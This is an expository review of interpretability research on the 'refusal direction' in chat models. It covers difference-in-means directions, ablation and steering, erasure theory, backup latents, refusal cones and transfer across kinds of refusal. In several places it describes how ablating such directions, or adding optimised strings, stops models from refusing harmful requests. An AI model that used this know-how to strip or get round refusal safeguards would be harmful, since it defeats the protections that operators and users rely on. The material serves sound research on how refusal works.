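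Kwon had earlier concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The evidence came from a collection full of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the directions for harmful content and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in the deeper layers. But many of the refusals in that collection were responses to alarming words in harmless prompts, so the refusal direction partly encoded such words. Kwon withdrew the conclusion after running the four-group experiment. A confound can therefore make two related things look separate, as well as make a mixture look like one concept.

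In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger dependence on wording. They trained classifiers on activations to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, then tested them on harmless rewrites that kept the original phrasing, such as a request for instructions on making bread instead of a bomb. The classifiers recognised only 8 to 37 per cent of the rewrites as benign. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. When asked directly, the models judged at least 96 per cent of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts correctly. The models had information about harm available, but the classifiers had relied on phrasing, which separated the training sets just as well.

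These were trained classifiers, not differences in means, though both can exploit the same imbalance. Wang and colleagues' classifiers raised false alarms on 40 to 80 per cent of harmless prompts with alarming words, while Kwon's probe did so on 12 per cent. When Kwon added a second source of harmful prompts to the training data, the rate rose to 64 per cent, so even within one study it depended heavily on the training prompts.

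Scherbakov and colleagues ran the largest experiment with matched texts. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, including honesty and deception, language models wrote a shared setup and then two stories from it, one for each side. Each side had 1,000 stories. The resulting vectors almost perfectly classified stories in languages and genres not used to compute them. They also identified examples in real conversations and web pages, and steering with them usually changed replies in the intended direction.

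Accurate classification required far fewer stories than a stable direction did. With eight stories per side, a vector ranked a story of one kind above a story of the other 81 to 93 per cent of the time, but two vectors for the same concept, computed from different stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity was 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories per side, the number of prompts that Arditi and colleagues used, and exceeded 0.99 with 500.

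This agreement rules out noise but not confounds. If the language models tended to write deceptive characters as nervous, every version of the deception vector would include nervousness to the same degree. The tests on real text make this less worrying, but Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a large component along a vector may come from a correlated direction.

Matched prompts provide little evidence about refusal itself. The personal replication on Qwen 1.8B compared a direction from closely matched prompts with one from unrelated prompts. At layer 14, the two suppressed refusal about equally well, scoring 0.894 and 0.896 with an AI judge, and the matched direction left the text slightly more coherent (0.968 against 0.948). The replication describes the unrelated set as randomised pairings. If that means the same prompts in a different order, the two directions were identical and the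 differences in score are noise. By contrast, *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) reports a test of ten prompts on a 2-billion-parameter model, in which unmatched prompts yielded a working refusal direction and topic-matched prompts did not.

### A variable with no average difference

A mean difference can also miss something that the activations encode perfectly. Suppose one coordinate records the model's answer to a yes-or-no question, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and another records the correct answer according to the model's own information. The model answers honestly when the two match and falsely when they differ. Whether they differ is an exclusive-or, a condition that is true when exactly one of two things holds.

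If yes and no are equally common, the honest cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which average (0, 0). The dishonest cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which also average (0, 0). The difference in means is zero, so there is no direction to ablate, even though the two coordinates together determine whether each answer is honest. With real data, the averages would differ slightly by chance, and normalizing that difference would produce a unit vector that reflects only noise.

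*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a neural network that generates particle-physics data, also notes that the responses of individual pairs can be large and still cancel in the mean. A difference in means can still find the variable at a later layer. For example, a layer that computes the absolute difference between the two coordinates outputs 0 for honest answers and 2 for dishonest ones, so the means differ after that layer. A null result therefore applies only to the layer and the set of prompts tested.

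An unbalanced set of prompts creates the opposite problem. Suppose the correct answer is always yes. The honest case is (1, 1) and the dishonest case is (−1, 1), so the difference in means is (−2, 0), which is the direction for answering no. This direction classifies every answer correctly as honest or dishonest on these questions, but misclassifies every answer when the correct answer is no. *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts Marks's observation that models commonly do contain linear directions for exclusive-ors, and that training data with one variable held fixed cannot distinguish such a direction from the direction for the other variable.

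### What success in both tests implies

Ablating the refusal direction r stopped refusals, and adding it caused them, on prompts that were not used to compute it. These results essentially rule out the possibility that r contains only irrelevant features. If later layers read nothing along r that affects refusal, then removing or adding a component along r would leave everything they do read unchanged. However, transformers rescale the activation before each layer reads it, so a large addition along an irrelevant direction shrinks everything else. Steering with random vectors of equal length can check for this effect.

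The reply establishes that the direction overlaps with a cause, but the overlap may be small. If the averages in the three-feature example differ by 9, 3 and 1 instead, the direction's cosine with the third feature, the intention to refuse, is only 0.10. Both tests still succeed, because ablation reduces the typical harmful prompt, (9, 3, 1), to zero and adding the full difference gives a harmless prompt the usual amount of intention. But on a benign prompt that the model wrongly refuses, (0, 0, 1), ablation removes only about 1 per cent of the intention. Testing on new prompts of the same kind as the original ones cannot reveal this, because the three features rise and fall together on those prompts too. Arditi and colleagues selected the candidate direction with the strongest effect, which makes such a poor direction less likely, but they selected it using the same kind of prompts.

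The reply also does not show the cause, which could be harm, alarming words or the intention to refuse. The vector alone may not show it either, because different mixtures of features can add up to the same vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves that, in its model of steering, this ambiguity makes it impossible to predict from the difference vector even whether a steering vector will help or hurt.

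The cosine between an average difference and a known direction helps show what the difference contains only when compared with a suitable baseline. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that activations just before the reply effectively occupy 8 to 15 dimensions. In a space that small, unrelated directions can have cosines of 0.4 or 0.5.

Editing the parts separately is more informative. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) removed one suspected component from averaged steering vectors and repeated the steering. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points for vectors computed from prompts and answers together, which suggests that the component contributed to the effect.

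Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a similar idea to a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked sparse autoencoder latents by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The top 200 in each ranking shared only 22 latents. Ablating sets of shared latents flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, against 6 per cent for latents that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. The probe's direction therefore overlapped with causes of the model's answers, as we would expect if the reply is right. But in one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False" and the model became no more accurate, because the shared latents had pushed it towards saying "True" whether or not the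 statement was true.

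## Tests of whether ablation removes the information

An ablation experiment is evidence that a model needed some information only if the edit made that information unavailable. A model that stops refusing may no longer represent which requests are harmful, or it may still represent this in a form that the rest of the network does not use. Its replies look the same in both cases, but a new linear probe trained on the ablated activations can distinguish them. If the new probe works as well as one trained before the edit, the activations still contain the information.

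### Refitting the probe

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, applied this refit test to small networks that track a running state. In the first task, parity, a network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the second it outputs how deeply nested a sequence of brackets is, and in the third it combines a series of permutations. Jiang trained five kinds of network four times on each task, for 60 runs in all.

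In each run, Jiang trained a linear probe to read the correct answer from one layer, ablated the probe's direction and trained a fresh probe. In 58 of the 60 runs, the fresh probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. For a transformer on the bracket task, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000, although the ablation reduced the model's own accuracy on the task by close to a third. If the information survives an ablation, the change in task accuracy doesn't show whether the model needed that information, although researchers usually take a large drop to mean that it did and a drop near zero to mean that it did not.

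Jiang explains the result with two coordinates. Suppose a layer stores a variable y, which is either 1 or −1, in both coordinates of h = (y, y). A probe reads the first coordinate, so its direction is (1, 0). Ablating this direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, −1). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model fails at its task if later layers use the first coordinate and performs as before if they use the second, but the layer still contains y in both cases.

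### Removing directions until no probe works

Iterative nullspace projection is a more thorough form of erasure, introduced by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) in *Null It Out*. They found that removing one classifier's direction is often not enough, because several directions can each partly capture the same property. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
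2. Subtract from every activation its component along the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the number of removed directions reaches a preset limit.

In the example, the first round removes one copy of y and the second round removes the other.

To test whether a model depends on the property, Jiang ablated all the collected directions at once while the model performed its task. Removing many directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so Jiang also ablated an equal number of random directions. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which updates a running state instead of using attention. Both are pretrained models fine-tuned on the tasks. A loss of 1 means accuracy fell to chance.

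| Task and model | Loss, probe directions ablated | Loss, random directions ablated | Accuracy of a fresh probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.54 (chance 0.50) |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.64 (chance 0.50) |
| Brackets, Pythia | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.42 (chance 0.09) |
| Brackets, Mamba | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.49 (chance 0.09) |

The parity results are the clearest, because on the bracket task Jiang removed 256 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was already harmful. Results also varied widely between the four fine-tuning runs behind each average, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. The erasure was usually incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds.

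The smaller networks showed a similar contrast. On the parity and permutation tasks, ablating a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, but ablating the whole collection reduced it by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. The contrast may be less stark, because an appendix lists losses of 19 and 32 per cent from ablating a single direction in two of the networks on parity.

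In one run, after the procedure had removed 23 directions, a newly trained probe performed at chance, but the model still solved the parity task. The network may have stored the answer in a form that linear probes cannot read, or recovered it from elsewhere.

All of these networks are small and none of the tasks involves safety, so the experiments cannot show how a chat model represents harm. They do show that the information can remain after an ablation, whether behaviour changes a lot or a little.

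### Equal averages and linear predictors

The refusal direction comes from a difference in means, not from a probe, and this changes what ablation removes. In the example h = (y, y), the two averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the difference in means points along (1, 1). Ablating that direction sends both activations to (0, 0) and removes both copies of y at once. A probe only needs enough coordinates to separate the two groups, whereas the difference in means includes every coordinate whose average differs between them. (A probe that penalises large weights, as Jiang's did, would divide its weight evenly between two exact copies and find the same direction. The two methods come apart when one copy is noisier than the other.)

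If d is the difference in means, ablating a direction r changes it to d − r(r·d), which is zero only if r is parallel to d.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that if every group has the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected convex loss than the best predictor that ignores the activation and always gives the same output. A linear predictor multiplies an activation by fixed weights and adds a constant. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their separate losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, is convex.

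The proof uses the convexity of the loss. For any linear predictor, the average loss on a group is at least the loss at the average prediction for that group. Because the predictor is linear, this average prediction equals its prediction for the group's average activation. If the groups share an average activation, this prediction is the same for all of them. The predictor's loss is therefore at least that of a predictor that always outputs this one value.

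Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse for cross-entropy: if no linear predictor can beat a constant one, the class means must be equal. This explains Jiang's result, because ablating a probe direction that is not parallel to the difference in means leaves part of that difference, which a new probe can use.

For a property with two values, projecting out one well-chosen direction is enough to remove the linear information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this on gender information in word representations. One projection along the difference in means removed about as much linear information as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

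Extra damage from erasure can change which layer an experimenter identifies as most important. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from single layers of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing this information, and harmed the model most when applied at layer 6. Their own method, LEACE, makes the smallest edit that equalises the average representations of the different parts of speech. It removed 17 dimensions and harmed the model most at layer 11.

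The same concern applies to Jiang's losses of 0.71 and 0.89. Parity has two values, so removing one direction would have equalised their averages, but the procedure removed up to 256 directions. Removing random directions controls for the number removed, but not for other useful information the probe directions may contain. The losses could therefore overstate how much the models depended on parity itself, although incomplete erasure tends to make them understate it.

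### Where the guarantee holds for refusal

If a researcher ablates the refusal direction once, at the layer and token position it came from and on the same prompts used to compute it, the harmful and harmless prompts will have identical average activations there. By the theorem, no linear probe trained with a convex loss can then recover which set a prompt came from, so Jiang's criticism does not apply to this case.

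The guarantee does not extend to other layers, where the difference in means generally points in another direction. Arditi and colleagues ablated the same vector at every layer and token position, which leaves any part of the difference at those layers that is not parallel to the vector. The guarantee can fail even at the original layer, because edits to earlier layers change the activations that reach it, and the averages may then differ along a new direction. Belrose and colleagues warn of this problem when researchers compute every layer's erasure from the unedited model and then apply them all at once. They avoid it by computing the erasures in layer order, each from activations that already reflect the previous ones.

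It does not extend to other prompts either. The averages for 128 harmful requests will differ slightly from the averages for another 128 of the same kind, and may differ greatly from the averages for requests in another language or about another type of harm.

It also does not cover nonlinear codes such as an exclusive-or, where the averages are equal but the coordinates together still determine the answer. A transformer's nonlinear layers could use such a code. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activation could contain the property in encrypted form. Nonlinear codes may matter little in practice for some variables. At the layers Jiang studied most closely, a nonlinear probe improved on a linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points.

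*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even some linear scores fall outside the theorem, because ranking prompts is not the same as minimising a convex loss. Suppose harmless prompts always score 0, while harmful ones score 1 in 90 per cent of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, yet a harmful prompt outranks a harmless one 90 per cent of the time.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a refit test on four chat models, in which a new probe for harm was trained after a refusal direction was removed. The probe used activations pooled across the words of the request. After ablation, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 94.9 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5, compared with 92.9 per cent without ablation. In the other three models, it did so over 99 per cent of the time after ablation. The refusal direction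 came from a classifier fitted at the last token, not from a difference in means over the pooled activations, so the theorem did not imply that ablation would erase the information. The result still shows that removing a refusal direction can leave harmfulness easy to detect from the same layer.

Related information can survive even the removal of a difference in means. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* removed a difference in means from a single layer of an OLMo, a Qwen and a Llama model, then trained new probes to identify moral content. Probe accuracy was 1.0 both before and after the removal. In one model, refusals on a mixed set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25 per cent to zero, while scores on 48 moral judgements barely changed. This is also consistent with the theorem, because moral content is a different property from whether a request belongs to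 the harmful set.

These results count against the claim that an ablated model no longer has the information that a request is harmful. They are consistent with the weaker claim that refusal passes through a bottleneck, since blocking the bottleneck could stop refusal without removing that information. A refit test would need to fail across layers, token positions and kinds of prompt to support the stronger claim, and nonlinear probes would need to fail as well.

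### Interventions through a dormant pathway

An edit can also change behaviour through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is x, and it comes only from the third value, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0.

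They then used activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one run into another. With an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Replacing their component along the diagonal of the first two coordinates with the component from a run on 5 gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if the input had changed, but the third hidden value is still 1.

Directional ablation can mislead in the same way. With an input of 5, the hidden values are (5, 0, 5). Ablating the diagonal leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), so the output is −5 + 5 = 0. The input seems to be lost, but a refitted probe could read 5 from the third value.

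Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can identify indirect objects. For example, if a text says that Mary and John went shopping and John then handed over some milk, the model predicts that Mary received it. The researchers used an optimiser to find directions representing which name came first. They ran one search in the hidden activations of an MLP, a part of a layer that processes each token separately. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in that space cannot affect the MLP's output. Replacing all of the MLP's activations did not weaken the model's preference for the right name, but replacing only the component along the optimised direction reduced it by 47 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent. Most of the effect therefore depended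 on variation that does not normally affect the model's predictions.

Patching the direction found in the residual stream reduced the preference for the correct name by 141 per cent, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. Without its ineffective part, the direction still reduced the preference by 128 per cent. Makelov and colleagues conclude that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

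Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that the third coordinate of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful one, also fails the test. Part of that coordinate's direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), cancels out in the output. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. A large fall in the effect therefore does not by itself show that a direction is spurious.

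Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that patching such a direction may simply produce the second fact's answer, and that the direction needs testing on facts outside its training data.

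The reply is a stronger objection to the test than to the warning. Both sides accept that an edit can combine variation along a direction that has no effect with a normally inactive pathway, but they disagree about whether to call the result an illusion or a discovery about distributed representations. Either way, the toy network's output can fall to zero while its input remains readable. The refusal direction is less exposed to this problem than an optimised direction because it is a difference in means taken from the residual stream.

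### Backup features

The rest of the network can also respond to ablation. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of sparse autoencoder latents whose removal turns a refusal into an answer. They started with latents closely aligned with a refusal direction and discarded those that made little difference.

Of the latents that remained, 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were inactive on the prompts where removing them seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues left these inactive latents out of the ablation, the number of harmful prompts that the model answered, out of 861, fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. They infer that the inactive latents become active when the others are removed and help restore the refusal, which they call a hydra effect.

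In Llama, however, these latents may not be backup detectors of harm. After the ablation, 74 per cent of them became active on special formatting tokens, nearly all of those on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Llama processes each token without access to later ones, so its activations on the first token cannot depend on the request. A latent that becomes active there is responding to the ablation, though it could still affect refusal by altering how the model processes later tokens.

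The evidence from Gemma is stronger. Its backup latents became active on a wider range of tokens, and activating them on the first token changed the model's answers about harmless topics. At low strength, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strength it refused to discuss the topic. The same experiment on Llama produced only stray uses of the word "no". Both sets of results also depend on the particular autoencoders used. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30 per cent of their latents.

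Such backups are compatible with a bottleneck. If they affect refusal by writing along the refusal direction, ablating that direction at every layer also removes their contribution. The search began with latents close to that direction, so it was most likely to find backups that write along it. A backup that writes along a different direction would be a more serious exception. Searches restricted to active features would miss any inactive backup, a limitation that *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) identifies in earlier work on safety features.

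### Cones of refusal directions

More than one direction can pass the tests that Arditi and colleagues used. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for directions whose addition causes refusals and whose ablation stops them but barely affects responses to harmless prompts. They then looked for regions of such directions, called cones. A cone consists of every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. In two dimensions, it is a wedge like the upper right quarter of a graph.

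All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models tested had cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions. Each cone was checked by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. The weakest directions became markedly less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this decline was steeper in the smaller Qwen models. So even a single model has more than one refusal direction.

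A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation exceeds 6, and a harmful request produces the activation (10, 0). Ablating the direction (0.71, 0.71) leaves (5, −5), and ablating (0.71, −0.71) leaves (5, 5). Either edit stops the refusal, as does ablating any direction between the two. Adding ten times either direction to a harmless activation at (0, 0) raises the first coordinate to 7.1 and causes a refusal. These two perpendicular directions form the edges of a cone, even though refusal depends only on the first coordinate. If a cone had five perpendicular edges at equal angles to the first coordinate's axis, ablating any one of them would remove only a fifth of that coordinate. The edges of larger cones would therefore have weaker effects, as they did in the experiments.

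Perpendicular directions need not be independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but ablating either one reduced the other's presence in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating one does not change the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations at any layer. This standard accounts for the nonlinear effects that ablating a direction has on later layers.

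Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately meet this standard relative to the difference-in-means direction and to each other. Ablating any of these stopped refusals significantly more often than ablating random directions, though the effect weakened with each further direction they found. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

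The evidence shows only that refusal depends on more than the component along the difference in means, since refusal can stop while the activations remain as closely aligned with that direction as before. Independent directions may still act on the same later variable. In the example, ablating one edge of the cone leaves the component along the other unchanged, but ablating both removes more of the first coordinate than ablating either alone. Wollschläger and colleagues also used an optimiser to select every direction for its effect on the same target replies, and they acknowledge that this may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

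Wollschläger and colleagues chose the directions for their effects, so Makelov and colleagues' warning about dormant pathways is also relevant. To address it, Wollschläger's team checked whether text alone could influence one of the independent directions. They found strings that, when added to harmful prompts, greatly reduced the activations' alignment with that direction. The model's input can therefore change activity along the direction, but the strings, like the directions, came from an optimiser, and ordinary prompts may never change it in this way.

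## A refusal direction tried on other reasons for refusing

Chat models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm. A user may ask a text-only model for a drawing, request a summary without including the passage, or ask a safe question that sounds dangerous. Experiments on harmful requests alone can't establish whether the same signal underlies all these refusals. In a transfer test, researchers compute a direction from one kind of refusal, then ablate or add it while the same model answers prompts of another kind.

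### Two readings and their predictions

If the refusal direction also controls refusals made for other reasons, the model could have a general concept of "this request should be declined" that it uses whatever the reason. Or it could have separate concepts of harm, missing information and missing ability that each trigger the same mechanism for producing a refusal.

Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream records harm and another records missing information. A later layer adds the two, and the model refuses if the sum exceeds 6. Harmful requests give (8, 0), incomplete ones give (0, 8) and ordinary ones give (0, 0). The two refusal directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Adding 8 units of either one makes the model refuse an ordinary request. But ablating the harm direction stops only the refusals of harmful requests, and ablating the missing-information direction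 stops only the refusals of incomplete ones.

If the later layer writes the sum along a third direction, both kinds of request have a large component along it, and ablating it stops both kinds of refusal. So if different concepts trigger a shared output switch, ablation should have separate effects on the two kinds of refusal in early layers and common effects in later ones. If the model instead uses a general concept, the effects should be common wherever the model represents it. That concept should also influence more than the refusal itself, such as the model's answer when asked whether a request ought to be refused.

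### Eleven sets of prompts

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* applies the transfer test to Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B with 11 sets of prompts. Seven sets concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four are requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions with no determinate answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones.

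One of the seven safety sets, drawn from XSTest, is meant to represent over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests that sound harmful. But according to an appendix, the set contrasts unsafe prompts with safe lookalikes, so its direction would represent harm instead. The researchers also compared benign prompts that models refused with ones they answered. The resulting direction does represent over-refusal, and its cosine similarity with the direction for refused harmful prompts was only about 0.10.

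In Gemma, the directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were much closer, at 0.92, while the direction for missing information was nearly perpendicular to the one for general safety, at 0.13. Repeated samples from a single category gave directions with an average similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between categories.

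A similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common component than it seems, because ten of the 11 sets took their benign prompts from the same pool, so their directions start from roughly the same point. Suppose the averages for two refusal categories and the benign pool form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign average to the two refusal averages are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, even though the two categories are no closer to each other than either is to the benign prompts.

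### Adding any direction produces refusals

The steering test used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the highest strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 98 per cent of the harmful prompts and 88 per cent of the benign ones. The main exception was the missing-information direction in Qwen, which left the refusal rate at about 50 per cent.

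The near-identical results are partly a ceiling effect. At 30 per cent of the highest strength, the four directions unrelated to safety made Gemma refuse 38 to 40 per cent of benign prompts, while the seven safety directions made it refuse 56 to 82 per cent.

The directions also changed the reasons stated in Gemma's refusals. One prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady. Under the missing-information direction, Gemma replied that it couldn't understand the question, and under the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. A language model sorted the replies to 25 harmful prompts by their stated reason. With the missing-information direction, 76 per cent of Gemma's refusals treated the request as unclear, and with the general safety direction, all of them cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker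 in Llama, where two of the four non-safety directions produced safety refusals more often than any other kind.

These replies suggest that most of the directions represent a reason for refusing, which then leads to the refusal, as in the two-coordinate example. The directions also look more alike because the measure of refusal is broad. The classifier sometimes counted requests for clarification as refusals, such as when the model asked what kind of food a friend liked before recommending a restaurant.

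Some of the differences in style could be due to topic, so the researchers rewrote prompts to change the reason for refusing but keep the topic. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the recomputed direction raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had smaller effects of the intended kind, and two did not.

### Ablating the same directions

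For the ablation test, the researchers pooled new prompts from all 11 sets and measured how many refusals each direction stopped. The table compares this with steering for five of the directions:

| Source of the direction | Benign prompts refused after adding it, Gemma | Refusals stopped by ablating it, Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% | 2% | 14% | 13% |
| Assistance with crimes | 100% | 14% | 39% | 48% |
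| XSTest | 98% | 1% | 40% | 92% |
| Missing information | 88% | 0% | 18% | 1% |
| Missing ability | 96% | 3% | 15% | 1% |

The Llama figures may be too high. According to the appendix, the test prompts were ones that a Qwen model had refused, so Llama may have answered some of them even without ablation. The ablation figures come from the detailed tables in the appendix. The main summary gives different figures for XSTest, so its range for single-category directions is 0 to 74 per cent.

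Gemma's general safety direction stopped only 2.5 per cent of refusals even within the seven safety sets. A direction that fails on its own kind of prompt provides no evidence about transfer to another kind, so this result doesn't show that each direction controls only its own category.

The paper also reports that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals, which seems to contradict these low figures. That result comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers ablated one safety-derived direction and tested the effect on each set separately. They do not specify the direction's exact source. Each test included 47 prompts that Gemma normally refused. After ablation, Gemma still refused 0 to 15 per cent of them in the seven safety sets and 34 to 45 per cent in the other four. Ablating that direction therefore stopped most refusals of every kind, but a larger share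 of the safety refusals.

The summary table compares the single-category directions with one from mixed prompts, which stopped 87 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 70 per cent in Llama and 81 per cent in Gemma. Details in the appendix undermine the explanation this suggests, that a direction works on every reason for refusing only if it is drawn from many of them. The Qwen figure comes from 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts in the same collection as the general safety set. The Llama and Gemma figures are each the best of five attempts with a recipe that selected short questions with blunt refusals. When the researchers drew three prompts from every category without that filter, the averages were only 35, 38 and 46 per cent.

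The choice of prompts evidently mattered more than the number of categories. In Gemma, one direction from the general safety collection stopped 2 per cent of refusals, while the one from the curated 64 prompts stopped 76 per cent. The researchers filtered the first set by Gemma's refusals and the second by labels supplied with the collection, but it is unclear why this would make such a large difference.

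The curated direction offers a better transfer test, since it works on the kind of refusal it came from:

| Model | Safety refusals stopped | Other refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3 8B | 65% | 53% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 96% | 25% |

In Qwen, removing a direction computed only from safety prompts stopped three-quarters of the other refusals, so both kinds seem to depend on something in common. In Gemma, most of the other refusals remained. Some of these may be ordinary answers, because "I can't see the picture" is true when the user has not supplied one, and a model would not need a refusal mechanism to write it.

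### A shared core and a long tail of latents

To find what the directions have in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders for Gemma with 16,384 latents each. For each set, they ranked the latents by how much more often they were active just before the reply on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. They then compared the top 1,000 latents from each set.

The lists overlapped heavily. A core of latents appeared on all 11, and a long tail appeared on only one or a few. A language model labelled some of the latents in the tail as related to portrait drawing, audio transcription or threatening messages. The researchers propose that the core explains why every direction can cause refusals, while the tail accounts for differences in topic and style.

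The size of the core is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper reported 591, 517 and 421 latents shared by all 11 lists at the three layers it examined. The later version reports 878, 893 and 882, but these counts cannot be right given its own pairwise comparisons. At each layer, some pair of lists shares fewer than 800 latents, and all 11 lists cannot share more latents than any two of them do.

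The length of the lists may also inflate the overlap. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, report that about 91 latents are active on a typical token in a sparse autoencoder of the same size at one of these layers. If fewer than 1,000 latents distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, ties would fill the rest of each list. Breaking those ties in the same order for each list would then produce overlap between any two categories.

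Shared latents need not represent refusal either. One had the label "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on prompts about missing abilities. It may respond to something both kinds of request share, such as an instruction to produce something. The causal evidence comes from much smaller groups of latents. Steering along the average direction of ten highly ranked latents increased refusals, and random groups had much weaker effects.

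### Where the shared part begins

Khindkar and Povarova used ablation to compare refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's own instructions, such as its system prompt. They removed 250 latents at a time from layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and tested 20 prompts of each kind:

| Latents removed | Harmful requests refused | Requests about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
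| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with requests about the model | 95% | 35% |

Each ablation mostly affected its own category, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal depend on different latents at this layer. But the behaviour changed less than the drop to 35 per cent implies. By a second measure, only 10 per cent of those replies neither refused nor deflected the question, so Gemma had mostly switched to softer ways of declining.

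The result fits two separate circuits, but it also fits two detectors that feed one refusal mechanism. To distinguish these, Khindkar and Povarova repeated the ablation at layers 9 and 31. At layer 31, removing the harm latents also made Gemma more willing to answer questions about itself, by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The evidence for this common effect is thin, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.35. They favour separate circuits because the effects of the two groups of latents change differently with depth. But a single refusal mechanism would also produce separate effects at layer 20 and a common effect at layer 31.

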